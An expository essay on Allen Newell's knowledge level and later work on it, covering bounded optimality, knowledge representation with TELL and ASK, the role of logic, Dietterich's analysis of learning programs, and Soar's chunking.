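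*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, extended this logic to several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. The paper also introduced a logic of awareness, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani writes that the standard view came to be that explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness, but he disputes this view.

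Knowledge in Newell's sense resembles what Levesque calls implicit belief. But behaviour depends on what an agent can work out in the time available, and neither implicit nor explicit belief specifies that. An observer who goes by implicit belief will expect a schoolchild to factor 8,051 at once. One who goes by explicit belief will not expect her to add a new column of figures, because she has never held a belief about its total.

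### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian brought time into the definition of the right agent. They judged an agent by the value V of its behaviour, measured by a utility function and averaged over the environments E that it may face. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all possible functions *f* from what it perceives to what it does:

*f*\* = argmax V(*f*, E), over all functions *f*

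"Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. Often no program can compute this function in time. A chess program, for example, may find the right move far too late. Letting the agent decide how long to think doesn't solve the problem, because that decision also takes time and is often harder than the original one.

Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed bounded optimality, which compares only the programs *l* that a particular machine M can run:

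*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, M, E), over all programs *l* for M

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of possible programs, so at least one of the chess programs among them has the best expected score. Some program can always meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that reads the addresses on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the last. Another of their examples, a numerical one, fits such a machine if each correctly sorted letter earns one point. The machine has three procedures for choosing a bin and runs them one at a time. The fast one takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 points on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. At the deadline, the machine acts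 on the best procedure it has finished. Russell and Subramanian calculated the value of running all three in turn under a random deadline, and the other values follow from their definitions.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 10 seconds | Random deadline within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
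| Fast, medium, slow in turn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose only the slow procedure can read a certain letter. In Newell's sense, the machine knows where this letter goes, because its present procedures can work it out. Its goal is to sort letters correctly, so at the knowledge level we predict that it will use the right bin, whatever the deadline. But with 6 seconds per letter, the best program runs only the medium procedure and fails on this letter. A machine that always ran the slow procedure would sort nothing at that deadline. With 10 seconds, the slow procedure becomes the best choice, although the machine has the same procedures and data.

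Newell stated a law for predicting agents, while Russell and Subramanian set a standard for designing them, called bounded optimality. To use this standard for prediction, an observer would have to learn the machine's procedures and running times and assume that its designers had found the best program. A passer-by can predict the robot's route without any of this. Bounded optimality also doesn't resolve the princess's dilemma, because whoever sets the task supplies the utility function.

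Russell and Subramanian also questioned the usual way of building AI systems, which was to start with a program that would eventually find the right action and then speed it up. They suspected that such programs might be poor starting points for reaching bounded optimality, but acknowledged that they had not proved this.

### Is "approximation" an answer?

Newell expected the objection that calling the knowledge level an approximation was "a general purpose dodge" that could be used to dismiss any difficulty. He replied that his proposal included a second approximation, the symbol level, which explains the knowledge level's failures.

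This is a good reply to the problem of logical omniscience. An approximate law, unlike an exact definition, can survive a counterexample if something else explains it. That explanation can also be tested. If someone who knows arithmetic fails to factor 8,051 only because the search is long, she should succeed given paper and half an hour. If she has ample time, still wants the answer and never finds it, the observer was probably wrong to credit her with the knowledge.

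The reply is less helpful to someone who needs a prediction. Newtonian mechanics is also an approximation, but physicists can calculate how large its error will be at a given speed. Newell listed cases in which the knowledge level works and cases in which it fails, but gave no rule for sorting new ones. Such a rule would have to account for how long the agent takes to make an inference, which the knowledge level leaves out. He observed that people predict each other mainly from knowledge and goals, but also allow for forgetting, stress, and conclusions the other person has not thought through. He considered these mixed models untidy and not always effective, though often better than a pure knowledge-level model.

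Extra processing time doesn't help an agent whose beliefs contradict each other. A robot that believes a door is both open and shut would only derive more nonsense if it reasoned for longer by the standard rules of logic. To handle such an agent, Newell would have to restrict what counts as following from its beliefs, and he left that task to the new logics.

When an agent's goals conflict, Newell's extension, which adds preferences between goals, restores a prediction if the agent prefers one goal to the other. If it has no preference, the knowledge level makes no prediction, not even an approximate one. More time to think might not help the princess choose, either. Newell acknowledged that the approximation is imperfect "not just in degree but in scope", and these cases are better described as limits of scope. He accepted that some of them may be describable only at the symbol level.

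## How is knowledge related to the symbols that carry it?

Newell defined the knowledge level without mentioning programs, but his account of levels also required it to reduce to the level below. He therefore had to say what in a program corresponds to an agent's knowledge, goals and actions. Newell answered with a short table:

| At the knowledge level | In the program |
|---|---|
| Agent | The whole symbol system |
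| Actions | Symbol systems that include transducers |
| Knowledge | Data structures and the processes that use them |
| Goals | Further structures and processes, which encode what the agent wants |
| Principle of rationality | All the processing that goes into solving problems |

A transducer, such as a camera or a motor controller, turns physical signals into symbols or symbols into physical signals. Any amount of programming may surround it. For the delivery robot, taking route B is one action at the knowledge level but perhaps thousands of steering commands in the program.

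A goal is just more knowledge, so it needs no special kind of structure. The robot's program has to encode a state of affairs (the parcel in room 12) and the fact that the robot wants it. The program may also encode useful methods and a record of earlier attempts. Newell thought it mattered little whether these count as part of the goal or as part of the robot's knowledge of the world.

Knowledge corresponds to data structures together with the processes that read them, because data that no process reads cannot affect any action. The principle of rationality corresponds to everything the program does to solve problems, so we shouldn't expect to find a separate module for it. At the knowledge level, one principle applies to everything the agent knows, but the program underneath is probably a patchwork of interlocking parts. Newell compared the two levels to a baby's skin seen with the naked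 eye and under a microscope.

The reduction of the knowledge level to the symbol level is weaker than the reductions between lower levels. Engineers have routine methods for building a symbol-level machine out of registers, but Newell offered no such method for turning "the robot knows the building" into data structures. He defined a representation as a symbol system that encodes a body of knowledge. He treated designing a representation with particular properties, or measuring its efficiency, as a symbol-level problem.

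### Knowledge plus access

Newell summed up the relation in what he called a slogan equation:

Representation = Knowledge + Access

Access is the computation that delivers knowledge in a form the rest of the system can use to choose actions. The time this takes depends on how the program stores the data and what it needs to find.

Suppose the robot works in a building with 1,000 rooms and one person in each. One version of its program keeps a directory sorted by name, and another keeps the same entries sorted by room number. To find a name in the first directory or a room number in the second, the program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. This takes at most 10 looks. If the program has to search by the field that the directory isn't sorted by, it may have to look at every entry.

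| Question | Directory in order of names | Directory in order of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Which room is Okafor in? | At most 10 looks | Up to 1,000 looks |
| Who is in room 12? | Up to 1,000 looks | At most 10 looks |

Both programs give the same answers to both questions, so at the knowledge level they know the same things. They differ in how much computation each question takes, which Newell called the profile of computational costs that a representation imposes. If each look takes a tenth of a second, an answer takes at most one second in the good cases and up to 100 seconds in the bad ones. A visitor who waits five seconds for an answer may conclude that the robot does not know who is in room 12. Someone who knows how the program stores its directory can predict which questions it will be slow to answer.

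A directory that no process reads represents nothing, so the equation does not mean that one could subtract the access and inspect the remaining knowledge.

### Why describe the knowledge first?

Newell found this way of thinking in how programmers talk during design. His example was "this table holds the knowledge of co-articulation effects", meaning the ways neighbouring speech sounds change each other. Someone who says this may have no idea yet how the program will use the table. They are claiming that some process could use it to let the program choose actions based on this knowledge. If the process turned out to be too slow or to need too much memory, the table would still hold the knowledge, but the program might not be able to extract it usefully. Designers can therefore decide what a program should be able to do before they know how it will do it.

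The same distinction helps diagnose failures. If the robot fails to deliver Okafor's parcel, her name may be missing from the directory, or the program may be too slow to find it. More processing time would solve only the second problem. In Newell's sense, the program lacks knowledge only if the name is missing.

A programmer might also get the right action by rearranging the processing without adding any data. Newell expected that she would usually have brought in knowledge of her own to do this, though he allowed for lucky accidents. Suppose she makes the robot search the third floor first because she knows that most parcels go there. She has added no entry to the directory, but the new search order encodes that fact. Knowledge can enter a program through its procedures as well as its data, so the diagnosis is harder in practice than the directory example suggests.

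Newell presented his theory as a refinement of Herbert Simon's view. Simon had argued since the 1940s that the behaviour of a system well adapted to its task depends only on the task, and so does not reveal the system's internal structure. The two directories illustrate this, since a user with time to wait could not tell them apart by their answers.

### MYCIN, backgammon and conceptual dependency

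Newell also used the distinction to classify AI research. Every working program needs both knowledge and processing, but he thought a project's main scientific contribution was usually to one or the other.

MYCIN, a medical program that Edward Shortliffe described in 1976, contributed mainly to the knowledge level. Its makers captured what medical experts know in a form a program could use. To process that knowledge, they adapted backward chaining, a method researchers already understood well. The program starts from a possible conclusion, finds rules that would establish it, and checks whether their conditions hold.

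Newell's opposite case was a backgammon program by Hans Berliner, which beat the world champion. Such a program chooses moves by scoring positions, often with different formulas for different kinds of position. Suppose one formula gives the current position 60 points, and a harmless move leads to a position that another formula scores at 45. The program will avoid the move because the score drops when the formula changes, although the move hardly affects its chances of winning. Berliner discovered this effect and reduced it with a procedure called SNAC. Newell counted SNAC as a contribution to the symbol level because it greatly improved the program without adding to what people could state about backgammon.

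This verdict is harder to apply to the program itself. Running the old program for longer would not have corrected the jump, so by Newell's own test the program lacked some knowledge. After the change, an observer could reasonably say that it knew better which positions were good. The verdict makes sense as a claim about what researchers learned, which is how Newell worded it, but it does not imply that the program's own knowledge stayed the same.

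Newell's most disputed example was conceptual dependency, Roger Schank's scheme for representing the meaning of sentences as diagrams of actions, objects and causes. Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher who defended the use of logic, classed one of these diagrams as "pretend-it's-English" and argued that there was no effective way to know what it meant.

Newell replied that the diagrams stood for a simple model of the world, with five kinds of causal link:

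- An act results in a state.
- A state enables an act.
- A state disables an act.
- A state or act initiates a mental state.
- A mental act is the reason for a physical act.

The model's world contains objects with attributes, and some are actors, which have a memory and can perform mental acts. In the sentence "The room was hot, so Mary opened the window, and the cat got out," the heat initiates discomfort in Mary, and her decision to let in air is the reason she opens the window. Her act results in an open window, which enables the cat to leave. A program with this model can answer what let the cat out, although the sentence never states that the cat used the window.

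Newell read Schank as claiming that mapping sentences into this model in the obvious way captures much of their meaning. Schank's program Margie first demonstrated this in 1975 by paraphrasing sentences and drawing inferences from them. Many researchers had expected the program to reveal what the diagrams really meant, and were disappointed to find the usual mechanisms of a large AI program. Newell thought they had missed the point, because Margie was only supposed to implement the model, just as a program that solves differential equations is not supposed to add anything to the mathematics. He admitted that this interpretation was his own, since Schank and his colleague Robert Abelson preferred to call their scheme a causal syntax.

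### What logic is for

Logic had fallen out of favour with many AI researchers after resolution failed. Newell wanted to restore it to one of its roles and let alternatives compete with it for the other.

An agent can represent knowledge in logic. The robot might store "Okafor is in room 12" as a formula and use a theorem prover to work out where to go. But it could also use a map or a table, and people use pictures, remembered scenes and written texts. Newell gave logic no special status among representations. An agent needs fast, reliable access to a great deal of knowledge, and experience in the 1960s had shown that theorem provers could have trouble providing it.

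A scientist who wants to state exactly what an agent knows needs both the data and explicit procedures for getting knowledge out of them. A person can learn a lot from a photograph, but in 1980 nobody could fully describe the procedures involved, so a photograph was something to study and could not serve as a tool of analysis. The rules of inference of a logic, by contrast, are written down and well understood. Algebra and chemical notation come close to this standard. Newell concluded that finding out exactly what knowledge a map, a program or a chess position contains requires logic, even if the agent itself does not use logic.

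Newell applied this view to a new textbook by Nils Nilsson, which presented AI in the language of first-order logic. He admired the book and approved of that choice. But it introduced logic together with resolution theorem proving, which gave students the impression that logic was mainly a tool programs use to solve problems. Newell thought that impression was wrong.

John McCarthy disagreed with Newell about the role of logic. Newell once said to McCarthy in public that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge, not for reasoning by intelligent agents, and reported that "he denied it flat out". The denial is consistent with *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), in which McCarthy and Hayes wanted the program itself to reason in logic, choosing its actions by working out in a formal language which strategy would reach its goal.

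Yet McCarthy and Hayes had also drawn a distinction close to Newell's. Epistemological adequacy concerns whether a representation can express the relevant facts, and heuristic adequacy concerns the reasoning that gets from those facts to a solution. In a 1977 lecture, McCarthy described the epistemological part of AI as the study of which facts are available to an observer, how a computer's memory can represent them, and which rules permit legitimate conclusions from them. He placed the problems of search in the heuristic part. Newell expected both men to support his theory, and perhaps to regard it as a mere refinement of their own. But he complained that McCarthy treated the question of whether some knowledge has an adequate representation as the question of how to write that knowledge in logic.

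They differed over one of McCarthy's puzzles. Someone tells a program that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but it should say that it does not know whether Pat knows Mary's number. Standard logic lets one replace a term with another that refers to the same thing. This correctly implies that Pat dialled Mary's number, but it also wrongly implies that Pat knows Mary's number, even if she has no idea that Mary shares it with Mike.

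Newell thought the difficulty disappeared if the program modelled Pat as an agent with her own data structures. Her store has an entry for Mike and, as far as the program can infer, none for Mary. Robert Moore had already identified problems with this solution. If the program knows only that Pat knows either Mike's number or his address, it cannot determine which entry to put in her store. Representing that Pat does *not* know the number is even harder. Newell answered that this is no different from knowing that a box is either red or blue inside. In both cases, the program needs a description of the model, not just one instance of it.

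Accepting that answer means accepting much of McCarthy's case. Logic is good at handling descriptions with "or" and "not", and here the program needs them for its own reasoning about Pat. Newell had separated the scientist who analyses knowledge from the agent who uses it, but an agent that reasons about other agents has to both analyse knowledge and use it. Newell's objection to making logic the only representation still holds, because the robot doesn't need formulas to find a room. But the puzzle is grounds for having some programs reason in logic, or in something with similar powers.

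### TELL and ASK

Newell's address contained almost no mathematics. Daniel Bobrow, quoted by Basden, reported that Newell's main surprise and regret was that nobody had worked out the idea in technical detail. Hector Levesque did much of this work for the part of the idea that concerns knowledge, first with colleagues and then alone.

He began from a practical problem. In the early 1980s, many systems stored knowledge as networks of descriptions, and their users drew conclusions from the shape of the network. *Krypton* (Brachman, Fikes and Levesque, 1983) gives the example of someone who counts the nodes directly below "rock" to find out how many kinds of rock there are. The count depends on which descriptions someone happened to create. It looks safe if the nodes are igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rock, but the language also allows nodes for large rock and grey rock.

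Their system, Krypton, hid the network. Instead of asking what structures the system should maintain for a user, Brachman and colleagues asked what it should do for one. A user could reach the knowledge base, the system's store of knowledge, only through two kinds of operation. For statements about the world, these were:

- TELL: knowledge base × sentence → knowledge base
- ASK: knowledge base × sentence → {yes, no, unknown}

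TELL takes a knowledge base and a sentence and returns a new knowledge base whose description of the world implies that sentence. ASK returns an answer without changing the knowledge base. Krypton had a separate pair of operations for definitions, so a user could ask whether "a person with at least one child" covers everyone who is "a person with at least three children". The programmers could still change the underlying structures. The two directories in the earlier example would count as the same knowledge base, because the same TELLs lead to the same answers.

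Levesque's general theory, *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation* (1984), defines knowledge bases by what one can ask them or tell them about a subject. It also extends the language so that sentences can refer to what the knowledge base itself knows. Motta (2002), in *The logic of knowledge bases*, explains the later version of the theory, which Levesque developed in a book with Gerhard Lakemeyer. This version adds a symbol K for "it is known that". A system with incomplete knowledge needs K to state where the gaps are. If its knowledge were complete, K would be unnecessary, because what it knew and what was true would coincide.

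A system might know that Mary has a teacher without knowing who the teacher is. Logicians write the two kinds of knowledge as follows, where ∃x means "there is someone, x, such that":

- K ∃x Teacher(x, Mary): the system knows *that* someone is Mary's teacher.
- ∃x K Teacher(x, Mary): there is someone *of whom* the system knows that she is Mary's teacher.

Only the position of K differs. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) recounts that Jaakko Hintikka drew the same contrast in 1962 and called the two propositional knowledge and knowledge of objects. Philosophers call them *de dicto* and *de re*. The difference affects what a system should do. A robot with a letter for Mary's teacher can deliver it if it knows who the teacher is, but if it knows only that Mary has a teacher, it first has to find out who that is.

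To define TELL and ASK exactly, Levesque and Lakemeyer describe what a system knows by the set of possible worlds that its knowledge leaves open. Call this set *e*. For a sentence α, the operations are:

TELL(α, *e*) = the worlds in *e* where α is true

ASK(α, *e*) = yes, if α is true in every world in *e*; otherwise no

Suppose that only two people, Ana and Bea, could be Mary's teacher. There are four possibilities:

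| World | Ana teaches Mary | Bea teaches Mary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

A system that knows nothing about who teaches Mary starts with all four worlds. When told that Mary has a teacher, it drops world 4. If asked whether it knows that someone teaches Mary, it answers yes, because someone does in worlds 1, 2 and 3. If asked whether it knows of any particular person that they teach Mary, it answers no, because Ana does not in world 2 and Bea does not in world 1. When the system is then told that Bea does not teach Mary, only world 1 remains. It now knows of Ana that she is the teacher, although nobody has mentioned Ana.

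"No" here means that the system does not know the sentence is true. A user also has to ask about the sentence's negation to find out whether the system knows the sentence is false. Two "no" answers mean the same as Krypton's "unknown".

If someone now tells the system that Ana does not teach Mary either, no world remains. Every sentence is then true in all remaining worlds, because there are none, so the system answers yes to every question. As in Newell's theory, knowledge can only grow, and this TELL cannot withdraw a mistake.

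A computer cannot store such a set of worlds for any realistic subject, because the set would usually be infinite. Motta singles out a result that deals with this problem, the representation theorem, which shows that a program with a finite knowledge base can always carry out TELL and ASK using sentences of ordinary first-order logic, without the symbol K. Roughly, the program works out which individuals its stored sentences prove to be Mary's teacher, and replaces the part of the question that contains K with a list of them. If the program has stored only "Ana or Bea teaches Mary", the list is empty and the answer is no. Once it has also stored that Bea does not teach Mary, the list contains Ana and the answer is yes.

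This is more exact than anything in Newell's account. The set of worlds describes what the system knows, the stored sentences are its symbols, and the theorem shows that finitely many sentences can represent the set. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022, second edition) is about the relation between symbolic representations and abstract states of knowledge.

The theory still has the problem of logical omniscience, because ASK is defined to answer yes to every consequence of what the system has been told. For first-order logic, no program can always decide in finite time whether something is a consequence. Levesque and Lakemeyer therefore also cover forms of reasoning that a computer can complete quickly, including one based on explicit belief.

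The theory is also limited because it leaves out goals. Motta contrasts it with Newell's agent, whose knowledge matters because it leads to action. A knowledge base that only accepts statements and answers questions does not act on its own, so the theory makes Newell's medium precise but omits his law of behaviour. Motta adds that some researchers would object to separating knowledge from its use, because they think one cannot decide what knowledge a system needs, or how to represent it, without considering its task.

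Some programs that one can describe by what they know also have no knowledge base. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) compare two small programs that print the colours of things. The first has a separate instruction for each of snow, grass and the sky. The second has a knowledge base of facts and a rule that a thing has the colour of what it is made of, so it infers that grass is green because vegetation is. Both programs print the same colours for all three, and an observer can describe both by what they know. But if someone adds the fact that moss is made of vegetation, the second program can also print the colour of moss, while the first needs a new instruction to do so.

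### Mixed descriptions

At the lower levels, engineers can usually keep to one level of description and treat effects from the level below as errors. This is often impractical at the knowledge level. People mix the knowledge and symbol levels when they allow for forgetting in predicting each other's behavior. Newell observed that computer scientists also mix them when they describe a system as a program but describe each of its parts by what the part knows. For example, they say that one memory holds certain knowledge and that a message transfers it to another.

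Newell's main example was Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. Its designers divided it into modules called knowledge sources, for areas such as syntax, the sound system of the language and co-articulation. The modules worked at the same time and cooperated through a shared working memory, the blackboard, which held a common representation of the task. One module might propose a word that fits the sounds, and another might reject it because it does not fit the grammar. The designers could decide that the program needed knowledge of co-articulation before choosing data and processes to encode it. Newell found this attractive, "indeed, seductive", because such a system comes close to working simply by having knowledge and applying it.

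Describing a module by what it knows and wants risks bringing back the homunculus. If we say that a module knows syntax and tries to find a grammatical reading, we treat it as an intelligent agent, when intelligence is what the design was supposed to explain. Newell answered that in a finished system the designers must have replaced every such description with a symbol-level one. As they replace them, the parts become simpler and less like anything that could be intelligent. This answer works for a running program but is less reassuring for a plan on paper, where a box labelled "understands the speaker's intention" may hide the entire problem.

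Newell was more interested in why the description works so well for such simple parts. He attributed this to their limited goals and surroundings, both of which the designer controls. A syntax module's surroundings are the other parts of the program. If the designer ensures that the module receives only words and proposed phrases, a modest set of rules may be enough for it to do what an agent that knew the grammar would do there.

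A knowledge-level description can guide the design of Hearsay-II and summarise what its modules contribute. Newell also required a symbol-level description because only that can explain how the modules do it and how long they take.

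## What counts as learning, and as intelligence, at the knowledge level?

Newell allowed an agent's knowledge to grow, but he did not examine how programs learn in his address. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, took up the question in *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986). Of the existing programs he checked, only deductive databases did what one might expect of any program that learns. They knew more afterwards than before, and an observer who knew what they had learned could predict what they would do next. Few people regarded these databases as learning programs.

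### Two tests and three classes

Dietterich asked whether an observer can predict each program's behaviour from the principle of rationality, and whether what the program knows changes over time. A program whose knowledge changes learns at the knowledge level. In 1986 he framed the question about prediction in logic, asking whether a program's behaviour can be deduced from statements that do not mention its data structures. He later rewrote the analysis to remove some imprecision, and the new version, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, uses the principle of rationality directly.

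The rewrite also specifies what a program knows at a given moment. The observer imagines giving the program unlimited time and memory before it acts, and credits it with whatever knowledge its behaviour would then show. This follows Newell's remark about the chess program that does not know about repeated positions. The knowledge credited may not include everything that follows logically from the program's statements, because a program with a weak method of inference may never reach some conclusions.

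The two questions give three classes:

| Class | Can an observer predict it? | Does its knowledge change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | Yes | No | LEX |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | Yes | Yes | MRS |
| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | No | Yes | ID3 |

LEX, by Mitchell, Utgoff and Banerji, solves integrals. It starts with standard operations, such as integration by parts, and tries them in every order until something works. It then identifies which steps led to the solution and derives rules of thumb from them, for example to use a certain operation only on the product of any function and a transcendental one, such as a sine. These rules make LEX much faster. But with unlimited time it could solve every integral its operations allow even without the rules, so it has learned nothing at the knowledge level.

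MRS is a database that stores facts and rules and draws conclusions from them. After a user tells it that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it can answer that Socrates is mortal, but it does not know whether Homer is. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, it answers that Homer is mortal too. Its knowledge has grown, and anyone who knows what the user typed can predict its answers.

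Ross Quinlan's ID3 sorts objects into classes after seeing examples. Dietterich had it call objects pretty or ugly according to their colour, size and shape:

1. ID3 sees a small red square with the label "pretty". It adopts the rule that everything is pretty, so it would call a large black circle pretty.
2. It sees a large black square with the label "ugly". It now adopts the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly, so it would call the same circle ugly.

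Neither rule follows from the examples. Size separates the two squares as well as colour does, and ID3's choice of colour was arbitrary. The second example also contradicts the rule that everything is pretty, and the principle of rationality does not determine what an agent with contradictory knowledge will do. An observer can predict ID3 only at the symbol level, where the program stores its rule as a tree of tests and prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples. Machine learning researchers call such a preference a bias.

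A program's class depends on its behaviour, not its method. LEX generalises from examples, as ID3 does, to find its rules of thumb, but these rules affect only its speed. LEAP, which learns to design chips, proves its rules from what it already knows about legal designs. But it then prefers design steps that it has seen people use, assuming they are good as well as legal. Its knowledge of legality doesn't support that assumption, so Dietterich put LEAP in the same class as ID3.

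### Can extra knowledge explain the leap?

To save the prediction, an observer might credit ID3 with knowing from the start that either everything is pretty or everything is ugly. Its answer after one example would then follow logically, but the ugly square would contradict what it knew.

Dietterich based his broader objection on AQ11, another program that generalises from examples. AQ11 derived rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. To predict those rules by deduction, an observer would have to credit AQ11 with knowledge of soybeans before it had seen any data, and with different knowledge for every new subject. Dietterich called this absurd. He conjectured that no single set of beliefs about the world can replace a bias such as preferring short rules, because shortness is a property of the symbols. He had no proof, and he reported an exception that Benjamin Grosof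 had pointed out. If a program can express only finitely many rules, the observer can credit it with knowing that one of them is right, and the examples then rule out the others.

Dietterich considered probability theory the best available tool for extending the principle of rationality to such cases. Suppose that an observer credits a learner with the following degrees of belief:

| Rule | At the start | After the pretty square | After the ugly square |
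|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is pretty | 40% | 67% | 0% |
| Everything is ugly | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Red is pretty, black is ugly | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Small is pretty, large is ugly | 8% | 13% | 40% |

After one example the learner thinks a large black circle is probably pretty. After two it is sure the circle is ugly, because both remaining rules imply this. The new belief doesn't contradict the old one, because the learner never held the first rule as certain. This removes one of the two difficulties with ID3. The other remains, because the observer still has to find the numbers in the first column and would need a different table for soybeans.

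The lack of a prediction also makes such programs hard to evaluate. An improved LEX should give the same answers as the old one, but faster, so its knowledge-level description can serve as a standard of correctness. A program that generalises has no such standard, because whether its rule is right depends on the world. Dietterich pointed to Leslie Valiant's 1984 criterion, "probably approximately correct" learning. In any environment that satisfies the stated assumptions, a method must be very likely to find a rule that makes few errors. This lets researchers compare learning methods without claiming that any is rational in every possible world.

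### The grand master

Dietterich's verdict on LEX is harder to accept when the learner is a person. By the same standard, a beginner who has learnt the rules of chess already knows the best moves, so a grand master's years of study add nothing to his knowledge. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying".

He proposed dividing the player into two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search through every game. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions. It starts out empty and grows with study, so it learns at the knowledge level. LEX can be divided in the same way. Its collection of rules of thumb provides no guidance at first but much more later. This change isn't visible from outside LEX as a whole, because LEX outputs only finished solutions, which would be correct even without the learning.

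Dividing the learner gives the intuitive answer, but it makes learning depend on where the observer draws the boundary. Dietterich accepted that almost any part counts as a learner if the boundary is narrow enough. Even a simple memory unit does, since its output depends on what someone stored in it. The division also requires the observer to look inside the agent, which a knowledge-level description is supposed to make unnecessary. It may be better to accept that practice does not add to the grand master's knowledge, and to look for another name for what practice improves.

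### Problem spaces, impasses and chunks

Dietterich applied his analysis to Soar, an architecture that Newell was developing with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. An architecture is a fixed structure of memories and processes that is the same for every task. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) reported running it on about a dozen small puzzles and on parts of larger programs. The largest was R1, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. The Soar version covered about a quarter of what R1 did.

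Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of states and operators that turn one state into another. In the eight puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame, leaving one gap. The states are the arrangements of the tiles, the operators slide a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is a particular arrangement.

Soar's long-term memory consists of if-then rules called productions. A rule fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory, which holds the current situation, and it then adds information there. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, describe how Soar uses these rules to choose what to do. In the eight puzzle, a choice between three moves might go as follows:

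1. **Elaboration.** All the rules that match the present board fire in parallel. What they add may cause more rules to fire, and this continues until no rule matches. Some of the rules propose moves, and others may add preferences, such as that one move is better than another.
2. **Decision.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects a move if they settle the matter.
3. **Impasse.** If no rule ranks the three moves, the procedure can't choose. Soar has reached an impasse, in this case a tie.
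4. **Subgoal.** Soar sets up the goal of breaking the tie. It can try each move on an internal copy of the board, evaluate the results and create a preference for the best one. If it doesn't know how to evaluate a board, this causes another impasse and another subgoal.
5. **Chunking.** Once the tie is broken, Soar stores a new rule, or chunk. The rule's action is the preference that the subgoal produced. Its conditions are the features of the original situation on which the preference depended, which Soar finds by tracing back through the rules that fired.

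When Soar next encounters a board with those features, the new rule supplies the preference during elaboration, so no impasse occurs. Because the rule leaves out irrelevant features, it also applies to some boards that Soar has never encountered.

Without the new rule, Soar would have made the same choice, but more slowly. Dietterich therefore described chunking as "generalized caching", meaning that it saves the results of past computations in a form that can be reused in similar cases. He concluded that chunking by itself can produce only symbol-level learning. This mattered because chunking was the only way Soar learned, and Newell's group hoped it was a general learning mechanism.

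### How Soar stored new facts

The group replied that chunking can also store facts that come from outside, and Dietterich accepted that Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987), in *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, had shown this. This is difficult because a chunk's conditions include everything its result depended on. Suppose someone tells Soar that Fido is a dog, and Soar just copies the statement. The new rule amounts to "if someone is saying that Fido is a dog, recall that Fido is a dog", so Soar can't use it to recall the fact when no one is stating it.

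To avoid this, Soar builds its own version of the fact from elements it already has, such as the letters of the alphabet, and uses the statement only to choose among them. When Soar traces a result back to its conditions, it ignores preferences about which option is more desirable, because these normally affect how quickly it reaches a result, not whether the result is correct. The statement is therefore not among the new rule's conditions, and the rule can produce the fact when nobody is stating it.

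A rule with no conditions causes the opposite problem. It fires in every situation, so Soar would constantly recall true but irrelevant facts. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, solved this by having Soar compare each new object with one it already knew. They gave it three facts to learn: Fred is a cat, Fido is a dog and Carl is a dog.

- Fred came first, so Soar stored a rule that retrieves Fred if it has retrieved nothing else.
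- Given "cat", Soar retrieved Fred, compared the names and noticed that the second letters differ. It stored a rule to reject Fred and retrieve "cat" if the second letter is A.
- Soar separated Fido and "dog" from Fred in the same way, by the third letter of each name.
- Carl also has A as its second letter, so Soar retrieved "cat". It then separated the two by their third letters, R and T.
- When "dog" came up again, Soar found it and needed no new rule.

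The rules form a branching network that leads from part of a name to an object, where Soar stores what it knows about it. Rosenbloom and colleagues admitted that Soar had to go through "a number of contortions" to acquire facts this way, and that the network seemed somewhat ad hoc.

Soar's knowledge now grew when someone told it something, as MRS's does, but Dietterich still thought that Soar needed some further mechanism before it could generalise as ID3 does. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) responded by extending memorisation in Soar to induction from several examples. They treated memorising, generalising and explanation-based learning (deriving a shortcut from the explanation of an example) as variations of one process that reconstructs what the learner has seen. Explanation-based learning uses only steps in which the system already has high belief, while memorising and generalising also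 need steps in which its belief is initially low. This is a good answer to the charge that a system based on chunking can't go beyond its data, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's original question, because an observer still can't predict from Soar's knowledge and goals which generalisation it will make.

### Intelligence as the use of knowledge

Practice improves what Newell later called intelligence. According to the definition that Rosenbloom and colleagues take from him, a system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. A perfectly intelligent system would apply everything it knows to every goal. No physical system with a large body of knowledge and a wide range of goals can do this in the time it has.

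On this definition, a system can be ignorant and still intelligent. The delivery robot that walks up to a locked door because nobody has told it about the lock is making full use of what it knows. The grand master became more intelligent at chess through study, although by Dietterich's standard he knows no more than he did as a beginner. Chunking makes Soar more intelligent in the same way, by replacing a slow search with immediate retrieval.

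Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguished intelligence from generality, which is the range of goals a system can have, knowledge it can acquire and use, and ways it can interact with its surroundings. Under the definition, a robot that finds every relevant fact in a table of six entries is perfectly intelligent. This would be strange without the distinction, but the robot is unimpressive only because its range is so small. They acknowledged that the definition was controversial.

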